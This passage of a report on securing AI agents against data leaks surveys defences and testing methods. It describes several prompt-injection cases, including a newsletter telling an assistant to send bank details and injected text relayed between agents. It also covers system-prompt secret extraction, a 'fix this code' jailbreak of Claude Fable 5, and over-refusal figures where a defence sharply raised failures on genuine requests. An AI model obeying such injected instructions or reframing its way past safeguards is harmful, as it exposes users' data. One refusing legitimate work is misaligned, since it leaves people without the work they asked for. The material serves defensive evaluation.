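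Mailbox permissions would not have stopped this attack, because the victim's session had legitimate access to the mailbox. A test with only one account would also have missed the problem. Testers need at least two accounts, with a fake record in one of them, and they need to look for that record in everything the accounts share, including caches, search indexes and internal services.

### Narrow credentials for tools

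An assistant's tools need their own credentials, and the operator decides what each credential allows. The shop could give its assistant a credential that lets it read only one customer's orders and expires after ten minutes. A hijacked assistant could then leak that customer's orders but not the whole database. The order system enforces the limit, so it holds even if the assistant sends a request for other customers' orders.

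Testers can measure access controls without fooling the model. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), a study of limits on the authority that agents pass to one another, researchers assumed that an attacker had already taken over the model, and they inserted the attacker's tool calls themselves for 609 combinations of an ordinary task and an attack. The outcome therefore depended mainly on the controls outside the model, and a model that happened to resist the attacks could not make weak controls look strong.

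The assumption is reasonable. The study cites a Gray Swan contest in which attackers got all 13 leading models to follow injected instructions, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% over 272,000 attacks. The limits also lowered the agent's completion rate on ordinary interactive tasks by 8.6 percentage points.

### Approved destinations and Lockdown Mode

In the previous section's experiment, a list of permitted web domains stopped every leak, even though the model tried to contact the attacker's server in every run. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode applies the same idea to a consumer product. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes the setting as "deterministic", meaning that fixed rules enforce it. OpenAI offered it first to organisations and began extending it to personal accounts in June 2026.

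According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page, the setting limits or switches off several features that can contact outside servers:

- ChatGPT browses only cached content, not live web pages.
- It may not show images in ordinary answers or retrieve them from the web.
- Deep research and agent mode don't work.
- Users can't give code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing space, access to the network.
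- ChatGPT can't download files for analysis, though users can still upload their own.

The setting doesn't stop prompt injections from reaching the model. A malicious instruction in an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong, and OpenAI says it can't guarantee that no data will escape. The setting also leaves memory and conversation sharing unchanged and doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

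In workplaces, administrators choose which connected apps remain available. OpenAI advises them not to let an app write or post anything if an attacker might see the result. Read-only access is less risky, though the app can still supply the private information an attacker wants. Connecting an app doesn't override the app's own permissions, so an employee who can't open a file in the company's storage can't open it through ChatGPT either.

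Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed Lockdown Mode, which removes one of the three conditions for a leak by limiting the routes by which data can leave. It is therefore a good test of how hard those routes are to find.

*Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, 5 November 2026) reported that Check Point had found a way around Lockdown Mode that OpenAI had missed. ChatGPT can display a preview of a web page inside a conversation. Malicious content could escape the preview's restrictions and send chat data to an attacker. In the desktop app, this could happen without a click from the victim. The same flaw could also show the user a fake update or login page. OpenAI fixed it on 18 September, about seven weeks before the report.

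Lockdown Mode restricted the features that OpenAI had identified as ways for data to leave, but the preview provided another. The flaw was unrelated to how well the model resists jailbreaks. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026), published earlier in the year, in March, describes a similar problem, a hidden path to the internet from the supposedly isolated environment in which ChatGPT runs code.

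A safer design blocks all outgoing traffic except to approved destinations, so that a forgotten feature fails instead of leaking data. But the block has to cover the places where data can leave. The preview ran inside the user's app, so a firewall around OpenAI's servers would probably not have detected the leak. Testers should therefore record traffic from both the user's device and the servers, and repeat the test whenever the company adds a feature that can load outside content.

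The control is still useful despite a bypass like this, because an attacker now needs a flaw in the application as well as a successful injection, and the company can repair that flaw completely. But customers shouldn't take "deterministic" to mean that nothing can leak, since rules that work every time may not cover every way data can get out.

### Asking a person first

Some assistants pause before a risky action and ask the user to approve it. Software outside the model has to enforce the pause, because a hijacked model could otherwise skip it. The approval request should show the actual recipient and contents, since a hijacked model might describe the action misleadingly.

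People who approve requests become careless when almost all of them are harmless. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls this confirmation fatigue and adds that attackers may also trick people into approving requests. If one request in 5,000 were malicious, an employee who reviewed 50 a day would see a malicious one about once every 100 working days.

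A fair test would hide a few malicious requests among a normal day's work and count how many the employee rejects. Telling employees to look out for attacks would probably make the control seem better than it is. Asking for approval less often should help, but the software then needs a reliable way to decide which actions are risky.

### Following data with labels

Information-flow control labels each piece of data and copies the labels to anything derived from it. Software can then let an assistant read both a medical record and a web page, but stop it from sending the record to an address that came from the page.

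FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, uses two labels. One records whether the data comes from a trusted source, and anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted. The other lists who may read the data. When the system combines two items, only people who may read both can read the result:

$$\text{readers}(x, y) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y)$$

Suppose Maria, the builder from the previous section, asks her assistant to summarise her three newest emails and send the summary to her accountant, Tom. One of the emails is the attacker's fake newsletter. The labels might look like this:

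| Data | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Email from Maria's bank | No | Maria, Tom, the bank |
| Email from Tom | No | Maria, Tom |
| Newsletter | No | Anyone |
| Summary of all three | No | Maria, Tom |

FIDES would handle the task in four steps:

1. The planner, the model that chooses the tools, reads Maria's request, which counts as trusted. It asks to fetch three emails.
2. FIDES stores the untrusted text where the planner can't see it and gives the planner only a placeholder name.
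3. A separate model with no tools reads the emails and writes the summary. FIDES stores this under another placeholder.
4. The planner asks to send the second placeholder to Tom. FIDES confirms that only trusted data influenced the choice of tool and recipient, and that Tom may read the summary, so it sends the message.

The newsletter contains an instruction for the assistant to send Maria's bank details to the attacker, but the planner never reads the newsletter, and the model that does read it has no tools. Even if the planner tried to email the summary to the attacker, FIDES would block the message because the attacker isn't a permitted reader.

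The newsletter can still make the summary wrong, for instance by causing the second model to leave out the bank's email, because FIDES controls where information goes but doesn't check whether it is correct.

The labels can also block a transfer that Maria wants. If the bank had written to her alone, a strict rule would prevent Tom from receiving a summary of that email. Costa and colleagues describe a looser rule that permits such a transfer when only trusted data influenced the decision to send it. This assumes that Maria knew what she was sharing.

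In some tasks, the planner's next step depends on untrusted text. If Maria asks for a calendar entry for any meeting requested in her emails, the planner needs to get from those emails whether anyone requested a meeting. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no. That answer can't contain an instruction or a bank number, though an attacker could still cause a false "yes".

### How many tasks does FIDES lose?

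Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated tasks in four settings and prompt injections planted in the data. The percentages below are the share of tasks GPT-4o completed when there was no attack.

| Setup | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
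| FIDES, with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Without rules, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With rules, none succeeded against either. The rules alone were enough to stop every injection tested, and hiding untrusted text from the planner mainly helped the agent complete more tasks while obeying them.

AgentDojo's automatic scoring still counted three successful attacks against FIDES with rules. Costa and colleagues excluded all three after inspecting them. One of their reasons for excluding such cases was that an attack changed only the text of a message, without leaking anything or altering the agent's actions. That is fair for a test of data leaks, but a company worried about false information in its messages might count those attacks.

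The study's headline result, that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, compares it with a basic agent under the same rules. Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed about 50% of tasks, while the basic agent completed 42% with the rules and 84% without them. A company without such rules would therefore see task completion drop by about 34 percentage points if it adopted FIDES. A stronger model reduced the loss, at least for travel tasks, where FIDES completed 68% with OpenAI's o1.

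Many of the banking tasks that failed did so by design. Some required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, for example to arrange a payment. A rule against acting on untrusted instructions has to block this, because an attacker could have written the file. A better model couldn't complete these tasks without breaking the rule, but a person could approve the payment.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) tests a similar remedy called endorsement, in which a program explicitly accepts specific untrusted data for a specific purpose. Endorsement recovered some of the lost tasks but let through more attacks in one category. Human confirmation would also work well with endorsement, since it would be needed only when the labels conflict.

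### CaMeL plans before it reads

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, separates planning from untrusted data. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. Another model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text when the program needs it. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these records against security rules before each tool call.

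An attacker who can't change a program may still change the data it uses. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an assistant reads messages in a shared channel, finds Bob's email address and sends him the time of a meeting. If an attacker has posted a false address for Bob, the program runs as planned but the message goes to the attacker. CaMeL's labels record that the address came from an untrusted source, so a rule can block its use as a recipient.

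*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) shows how much the rules matter against attacks that disguise false data in this way. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence and 25.0% of the time when CaMeL's two models were used without data rules. CaMeL's normal rules lowered the rate only slightly, to 23.1%, while its strict setting stopped every attack. Complete rules are much harder to write for real workplaces than for a benchmark, according to the paper.

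The strict setting also tracks what an outsider could infer from the assistant's choices. Suppose Maria tells her assistant to order bricks only if her bank balance is above £10,000. The supplier never sees the balance, but if he knew her instruction, he could infer from the order that it was above £10,000. FIDES doesn't prevent such leaks because that would forbid many ordinary tasks.

Measurements of CaMeL's cost vary widely:

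- Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested it with five models on multi-step professional tasks. Success fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.
- In *The LLMbda Calculus*, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks with its rules switched on.
- *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks on AgentDojo but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw completed 59.

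Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off the data rules, so their figures don't include the loss from tasks that a rule would have blocked. A company that also enforced rules would probably see a larger loss. Their finding that stronger models lose less is still encouraging, because writing a correct program without seeing the data is difficult.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three agents, each protected separately by CaMeL, to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague called Julie. A database agent returned text containing a hidden instruction, and a coordinating agent passed it on to a messaging agent, which treated everything from the coordinator as a trusted request. The messaging agent therefore also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

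Giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, with the labels preserved, fixed the problem. In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the new channels. But GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the attacks were too weak to show how much it would gain from these defenses.

### Who may use a stronger model?

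Providers can also control access to a whole model. OpenAI does this for cybersecurity through Daybreak, a programme with two tiers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that block some legitimate security work. Daybreak Red adds models trained for advanced security research, including GPT-5.6-Cyber.

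On an OpenAI test of advanced requests, such as developing exploit chains, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with the usual filters and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue. Removing the filters made almost no difference, so the model's own refusals must have stopped nearly all of these requests. The test doesn't measure how much Blue helps with more routine defensive work, its main purpose.

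Defenders can benefit greatly from this access. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two unknown vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and reported them to Google. It also found over 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could give an attacker greater privileges. The security company SpecterOps says the model took less than a day to do work that earlier models had failed to do in weeks of on-and-off attempts.

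An outsider can't use a jailbreak to reach GPT-5.6-Cyber, because OpenAI's servers don't send outsiders' requests to it. But OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber from Sol, which already has strong hacking skills, and UK AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 appeared to leave those skills intact. The access rule therefore keeps outsiders from using a model with extra training and fewer refusals, but Sol still needs its filters.

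Access controls also require someone to decide who qualifies. When OpenAI introduced an earlier cybersecurity model in April, it told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers", according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). But it initially limited access to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. Such limits favour established defenders over newcomers, at least for a time. FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* adds that OpenAI is tightening restrictions on high-risk organisations and jurisdictions. This could stop some attackers, but also exclude an honest hospital security team in a restricted jurisdiction.

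OpenAI has tried to widen access through *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, announced in September, which commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. This money helps a small water company that can't afford the service, but it doesn't help a researcher whom the checks reject. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a forum post from before Daybreak, a user complained of passing an identity check in August 2025 and still losing access without an explanation. One complaint can't show how often this happens, but giving rejected users a clear reason and a way to appeal would make such mistakes easier to correct.

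Applicants also give up some privacy. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, they have to pass a government ID check and other identity checks. Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders* objects that this gathers sensitive personal data in one place. The objection is serious, because a list of verified security researchers and their identity documents would be valuable to the attackers the programme is meant to exclude. Deleting the documents soon after the check would reduce the risk.

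An approved account is also worth stealing. Since 1 September 2026, individual members have had to sign in with a hardware security key or return to ordinary access. A thief can't obtain the key through a fake login page, but could still misuse a computer where the owner is already signed in. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* also tells members to use the approved organisation and the intended API project. The hardware key may offer no protection against a thief who copies an API key from that project, so OpenAI still has to watch approved accounts for unusual use.

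## How can a whole layered system be tested for leaks?

Safeguards that each pass their own tests can still leak data when combined. The most direct way to check for leaks is to plant fake records in the complete system, attack it, and look for those records anywhere an unauthorised person could see them. Benchmarks that plant fake records test for leaks of confidential data, but most official guidance on assessing safeguards is about dangerous knowledge.

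A full assessment has eight steps:

1. List the data the system holds and who may see it.
2. State the attacker's access, time and money.
3. Plant canaries, which are unique fake records.
4. Test each safeguard alone.
5. Attack the full system.
6. Record whether anyone noticed the attack, and when.
7. Fix what failed.
8. Retest with variants of the attacks and with ordinary users' requests.

Suppose a software company runs one AI support assistant for 50 client companies, including a hotel chain and a dental practice. Each client's staff use it to search their own customers' support tickets. A hotel employee should never receive a dental patient's record.

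### Who may see what

The list should cover which tools may receive each fact, as well as which people may see it. *ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a table with a row for each private fact and a column for each tool, and marks each combination as allowed or forbidden. For example, a patient's symptoms belong in the clinical record but not in a payment note.

Hu and colleagues tested nine agents on 2,150 business tasks with no attacker, and compared what each tool received with the table. On the synthetic privacy-sensitive tasks, the agents scored between 92 and 98 out of 100 for completing the work, but they made about half of the possible forbidden disclosures in tickets and about a third of those in handoffs between teams. Because a support assistant writes tickets routinely, its owner should test ordinary work as well as attacks.

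Agents can also leak information to colleagues who shouldn't receive it. *CI-Work* (2026), which tested nine models as workplace agents, found more leakage when information flowed up a company's hierarchy than down. The agents generally leaked less to outsiders than within the company, so a tester who checked only external messages would miss much of the leakage.

### The attacker's access and budget

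One plausible attacker is a hotel employee with a valid login, who can question the assistant and read its replies. Another is an outsider who can only send emails that become support tickets. These attackers need separate tests because the outsider has to plant instructions in an email and find a way to get the data out.

The budget matters because a system that withstands an afternoon of testing may fail after a month. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving testers at least the resources and information that real attackers would have, and paying them well for success. The developer also shouldn't train its safeguards on the testers' attempts, except through the same repair process it uses after launch. Otherwise the safeguards may adapt to those testers' methods and look stronger than they are.

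### Planting canaries

In the support assistant, the tester could add an invented patient to the dental practice's records, with a made-up phone number and appointment. If that phone number appears in the hotel's account, the system has leaked. The tester should use a different canary for each client and each place that stores data, such as the database, the search index and the assistant's memory, so that a leaked canary can be traced to its source.

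The attacker shouldn't know the canary, because a model can repeat it from the attacker's own request and create a false leak. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) used software to hide the canary from the attacker, an AI agent steered by a researcher. They put the canary, a random 16-character code, in the system prompt of 363 models and told each model to protect it. The agent got the code from 296 of them.

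Each success shows that a model followed a user's request over its operator's instruction at least once. Serpa and colleagues caution that it doesn't show whether the model would consistently leak meaningful data, such as a medical history. The other 67 models weren't shown to be secure either, since 50 had not yet been successfully attacked and the researchers had discarded 17.

A random code is easy to find in a log but unlike most private data, so *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tests systems with three kinds of planted fake data: unique marker strings, realistic identifiers such as card numbers, and facts in ordinary language. On a labelled test set, searching for exact markers found 8% of leaks. Adding a search for identifiers raised this to 18%, and adding an AI judge that recognises paraphrases raised it to 93%. The judge is necessary because an assistant can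 reveal that a patient has diabetes without copying a word of the record. The judge also makes mistakes, so a person should check what it finds.

Safeguards may treat an artificial canary differently from a real record. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a study of markers for tracing AI agents, tested a filter that removes strings that look like identifiers without knowing which markers to look for. Such a filter could block a random code but let a diagnosis through. Labelling the canary "confidential" makes it less realistic, although the label may do little to prevent leaks. In *PrivacyPeek* (2026), 44 of 1,182 cases contained data with an explicit confidentiality notice, and only three of ten agents had lower leakage on those cases.

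### Testing the parts and the whole

Testing each safeguard separately shows which ones need repair. For the support assistant, testers can send the input filter a fixed set of requests and query the database directly for one client's records from another client's account.

Clymer and colleagues suggest testing account bans separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for weaknesses. In the main test, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account, which determines the penalty.

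The full test should use the same settings as the product, with every safeguard switched on. Testers should search for canaries in replies, tickets, tool calls, logs and, as in the *Silent Egress* experiment, network traffic. Even small technical differences can change the result. In *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) sent identical prompts to models one at a time and in batches. In one of 48 combinations of model and secret, the model leaked under one method but not the other.

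### The support assistant's results

Suppose testers make 2,000 attempts to get another client's data from the assistant, with these results:

| Stage | Attempts remaining | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to the assistant | 2,000 | |
| Passed the input filter | 600 | 30% |
| The model complied | 150 | 25% |
| Passed the output monitor | 12 | 8% |
| Delivered a canary to an unauthorised account | 3 | 25% |

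Multiplying the conditional rates, as in the earlier probability model, gives the overall leak rate:

$$0.30 \times 0.25 \times 0.08 \times 0.25 = \frac{3}{2{,}000} = 0.15\%$$

The output monitor's 8% rate applies only to the 150 answers that reached it. If the company loosened the input filter, different attacks would reach the monitor and its rate could change.

The final 25% isn't the failure rate of any one safeguard. Nine answers passed the monitor without containing a canary, perhaps because the database had refused to return the record and the model had made up a fake one. The database acts before the output monitor, so testers need the database logs to see how many of the 150 attempts it stopped.

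With three leaks in 2,000 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the overall leak rate is about 0.03% to 0.44%. Three or more leaks would be very unlikely if the true rate were below that range, and three or fewer would be just as unlikely if it were above.

This calculation treats the attempts as independent draws from one fixed pool, but future attackers won't draw from that pool. Suppose the testers tried 40 techniques 50 times each, and all three leaks came from the same technique. That technique worked 6% of the time, so an attacker who learned it would have about an even chance of a leak within 11 attempts. An attacker could also invent a 41st technique, whose success rate the test didn't measure.

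The leak rate also leaves out how much data each leak exposes. Suppose the three leaks exposed one patient's record each, while a competing assistant leaked once in 2,000 attempts but exposed 10,000 records. The competing assistant would have a third of the leak rate but would have exposed over 3,000 times as many records. An assessment should report the size of the largest leak as well as the rate. To estimate that size, testers could plant canaries at random so that they make up 1% of the database. A leak containing 100 canaries would then suggest that about 10,000 records had leaked.

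The severity of a leak also depends on the kind of data. *AgentLeak* defines a score that gives a diagnosis twice the weight of a phone number, but it reports no results for that score because the software recorded whether each channel leaked, not which fields leaked.

### Was the attack noticed?

Testers should record when they made the first attempt, when the first canary leaked, when the first alert appeared and when someone stopped the attack. The staff who handle alerts shouldn't know that a test is under way, or they will probably respond faster than usual.

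Suppose the first canary leaks at 10:00, an alert appears at 10:04, and someone closes the account at 10:30. At 100 records a minute, an attacker would have 3,000 records by then. Closing the account at 10:04 would have limited the loss to about 400, but even an immediate alert would have come after the first patient's record leaked. If the 1,400 attempts that the input filter blocked triggered no review of the account, a real attacker could also practise on the system undisturbed.

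### Fixing and retesting

Repeating the same attack after a repair proves little, so testers should reword it, translate it and deliver it by another route, such as an uploaded file. They should also withhold some variants from the engineers, who could otherwise tune the repair to them.

Retesting has to include legitimate work because a system can avoid leaks by refusing to do its job. In *CredLeakBench*, Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on seven models fake account details, then paired phishing pages with genuine ones. When the user told them to log in, the agents sent private information to the wrong destination in 19.9% to 76.7% of phishing cases. Asking Claude Opus 4.8 only to sort an inbox, instead of telling it to log in, cut its leak rate from 31.2% to 1.8% but raised its failure rate on genuine requests from 6.6% to 88.3%.

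For five of the seven models, supplying the official web domain and telling the agent to check it both reduced leaks and increased completed logins. This suggests that some leaks happened because the agent hadn't checked where it was sending the data, a problem an operator can fix without making the agent refuse more.

*CredLeakBench* uses a strict definition of a leak that includes sending a password to the correct site over an unencrypted connection. When told to log in, Claude Opus 4.8 did this in 90.6% of the cases that tested for it, and these cases account for over a third of its leaks in that setting. Sending a password unencrypted is a real weakness, but it is different from giving the password to a fake bank.

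A retest that finds no leaks can still have missed one. Feng and Stiller trained secrets into models and recorded the models' responses to every prompt in defined sets of 4,096. In 30 combinations of model and secret, at least one prompt caused a leak. A tester who chose 256 prompts at random from a set would be expected to miss every leak in 41% of those combinations. If only one prompt in 4,096 causes a leak, a random sample of 256 misses it about 94% of the time.

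Testing all 4,096 prompts shows whether any of them causes a leak, but the support assistant's users can write anything. Feng and Stiller prove that checking a reported leak is easy, while certifying that no prompt causes one is co-NP-complete for models in general. No method can therefore certify this efficiently in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. An operator can avoid much of this difficulty by proving something simpler, such as that the dental records never reach the model when a hotel employee is logged in.

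### AgentSecBench

*AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, May 2026) measures leaks and also checks whether the secret was still in the model's input. The benchmark has three tests, called games. In the first, a document contains an instruction to change the model's task. In the second, a tool's output contains a request for a forbidden action. The third puts a canary from one client's records in the context for a question about another client, much like the support assistant example.

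They ran eight cases per game on two very small open models, with six defences and a harmless version of every case, for 576 runs in total. The results of the client-data game come from 16 attacks per defence:

| Defence | Attacks that leaked the canary | Was the canary in the model's input? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Yes |
| Markers around untrusted text | 9 | Yes |
| Filter for suspicious lines | 2 | Yes |
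| Restrictions on tools | 3 | Yes |
| Only the permitted client's records | 0 | No |
| Combined defences | 0 | No |

Markers around untrusted text tripled the number of leaks, but 16 similar cases are too few to show that markers usually make things worse. Zero leaks in 16 attacks is also weak evidence by itself, since the upper bound on the true leak rate is about 17%. The last column is better evidence for the two successful defences, because it shows that the model never received the canary and so couldn't copy it.

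But the benchmark made that protection easy to achieve. Its records had clean client labels, and both successful defences also removed the canaries directly, whereas a real secret may sit in an unlabelled document and look like ordinary text. The scoring counts only exact copies, so a model that paraphrased a secret would pass. The attacks were also fixed in advance.

### AgentLeak

*AgentLeak* is much larger and covers paraphrased leaks as well as exact copies. El Yagoubi and colleagues wrote 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario gave the AI system 29 private fields, but the task required only three. The team ran the scenarios on five models, as single agents and as pairs in which one agent delegates work to another, and obtained 4,979 usable records.

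Single agents leaked private data in their final answers in 43.2% of runs, compared with 27.2% for pairs of agents. But the paired agents overshared in their messages to each other in 68.8% of runs. In 41.7% of all runs, data leaked into an internal message or the shared memory but not into the final answer. An audit of only the final answers would have missed about 60% of the runs with a leak.

A safeguard's location also affected which leaks it stopped. In separate scenarios without an attacker, an output filter cut the leak rate in final answers from 48% to 1% but left the rate in internal channels at 31%. In another test, a prototype filter on the internal channels cut their leak rate from 31.5% to 2.4%, but task completion fell from 78.6% to 73.9%.

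*AgentLeak* counts any sharing beyond what the task requires as a leak, even between two agents working for the same company, so not all of these internal "leaks" are thefts. In the support assistant, such a message would become a breach if another client could read it in a shared log. Attacks hardly changed the rate. Agents overshared in their messages in 69.3% of runs without an attacker and 66.3% of runs with the strongest one. The benchmark therefore mainly shows how often these agents overshared data during ordinary work.

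It also used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its percentages are a poor guide to current products. *CredLeakBench* tests newer models but covers only fake login and verification pages. Neither benchmark reproduces a service with many clients, provider-side filters and account bans, so operators of such services still have to run their own tests.

### From test results to a safety case

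The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, recommends a five-step process for developers:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what the developer is assuming.
2. Describe the safeguards within the system, the limits on who can use it and the plan for keeping both effective.
3. Gather evidence, with third parties either running the tests or reviewing the results.
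4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and explain why.

A developer can present that explanation as a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes a British defence standard that defines a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". The argument starts with one main claim and divides it into smaller claims that testers can check.

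Clymer and colleagues wrote an example for an AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. Testers measure how much time it takes to get past the safeguards, and a model converts that delay into a reduction in risk:

$$p_{\text{with}}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{without}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Here *p* is the chance that the attacker succeeds after a given amount of time, with or without safeguards. The attacker needs answers to *r* requests, could make *Q* requests a day without safeguards, and spends an extra *E*(*r*) days getting past the safeguards.

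Suppose an attacker needs 200 answers and can use ten a day. Without safeguards, this takes 20 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 60 days, the attacker needs 80 days for the same chance of success, and many would give up. The developer keeps testing after launch and promises to fix any dangerous weakness within a month. In one simulation, risk took three months to cross the acceptable limit after someone released a universal jailbreak, so a one-month deadline was fast enough.

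### What changes when the harm is lost confidentiality

This argument works poorly for private records because an attacker may need only one answer. If getting past the safeguards takes an hour, they delay the leak by only an hour. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests can cause significant harm, and they leave fast-moving threats to future work.

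An operator can keep the structure of the safety case but has to change most of its contents:

| Part of the argument | Dangerous knowledge | Confidential records |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A novice who lacks expertise | Anyone without permission, including another client's staff |
| When the harm happens | After days or weeks of help | When the first record arrives |
| Main measurements | Time needed to get many answers | Chance of a first leak, and the most records one leak can expose |
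| Time to respond | A month in the example | Minutes, to limit a bulk leak |
| Strongest evidence | Long attacks by skilled testers | Tests showing that forbidden records never reach the model |

For the support assistant, the main claim might be that no client can obtain another client's records. The smaller claims would be that the database returns only the logged-in client's rows, that clients share no memory or search index, and that the assistant can send data only to approved places. Testers can check all three without predicting every prompt, but they still have to look for leak routes nobody has listed.

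Three delivered canaries disprove the main claim, even at a rate of only 0.15%. A stricter output monitor could lower the rate to 0.05%, but the claim would still be false. The company should first find out why the dental practice's records reached the model during a hotel employee's session.

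## How is the severity of a bypass judged, and who should be told?

When a tester gets past a safeguard, someone has to decide how urgent the repair is and who needs to know. AI companies and governments had no agreed way of making either decision in June 2026, when a dispute over one bypass took Claude Fable 5 offline for nearly three weeks. Anthropic drafted a rating scale afterwards, but the scale is about help with hacking, as the dispute was, so it is a poor guide to leaks of customer records.

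### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 alongside Mythos 5, a less restricted version for trusted defenders. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Katie Moussouris, the security expert who reviewed their report for Anthropic, describes the test in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it complied when they asked it to repair the code instead. They then manually turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

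Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the findings with the White House by phone. It is unclear when Amazon first told Anthropic.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, because US export rules can treat giving technology to a non-citizen as an export wherever that person is. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes this as the first use of export-control powers to restrict an AI model.

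The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, considered them extraordinarily strong. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". This suggests that officials were satisfied with the revised model, but it doesn't show how serious they thought the original bypass was.

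### How serious was it?

Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports the administration's account, which David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave on 13 June. Sacks said a trusted partner had found a way through the guardrails separating Fable 5 from Mythos's hacking abilities. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei had declined. Sacks argued that it is hard to call a bypass anything but serious if it lets someone operate a cyberweapon.

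Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gives a different account, saying that the government's letter contained no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company said it had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already public vulnerabilities that other companies' models could find without a bypass. It also argued that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, so recalling models over them would stop almost all new releases.

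Moussouris saw only ordinary defensive work. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the restrictions, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. They argued that other models, including Chinese ones, could do the same work. But Kahn points out that the technique could also help attackers, since a model must find a flaw before it can repair it.

Sacks judged the bypass by what Mythos could do if the guardrails failed completely, while Anthropic judged it by what Amazon's researchers had obtained. Amazon's test can't settle the disagreement, because the researchers used flaws they already knew about. It showed that Fable 5 would cooperate, but not whether the same approach would reveal flaws that weaker models miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the comparison it describes covers only the vulnerabilities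 in Amazon's report. Trying the technique on harder, undisclosed flaws, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a comparison, would have been much more informative.

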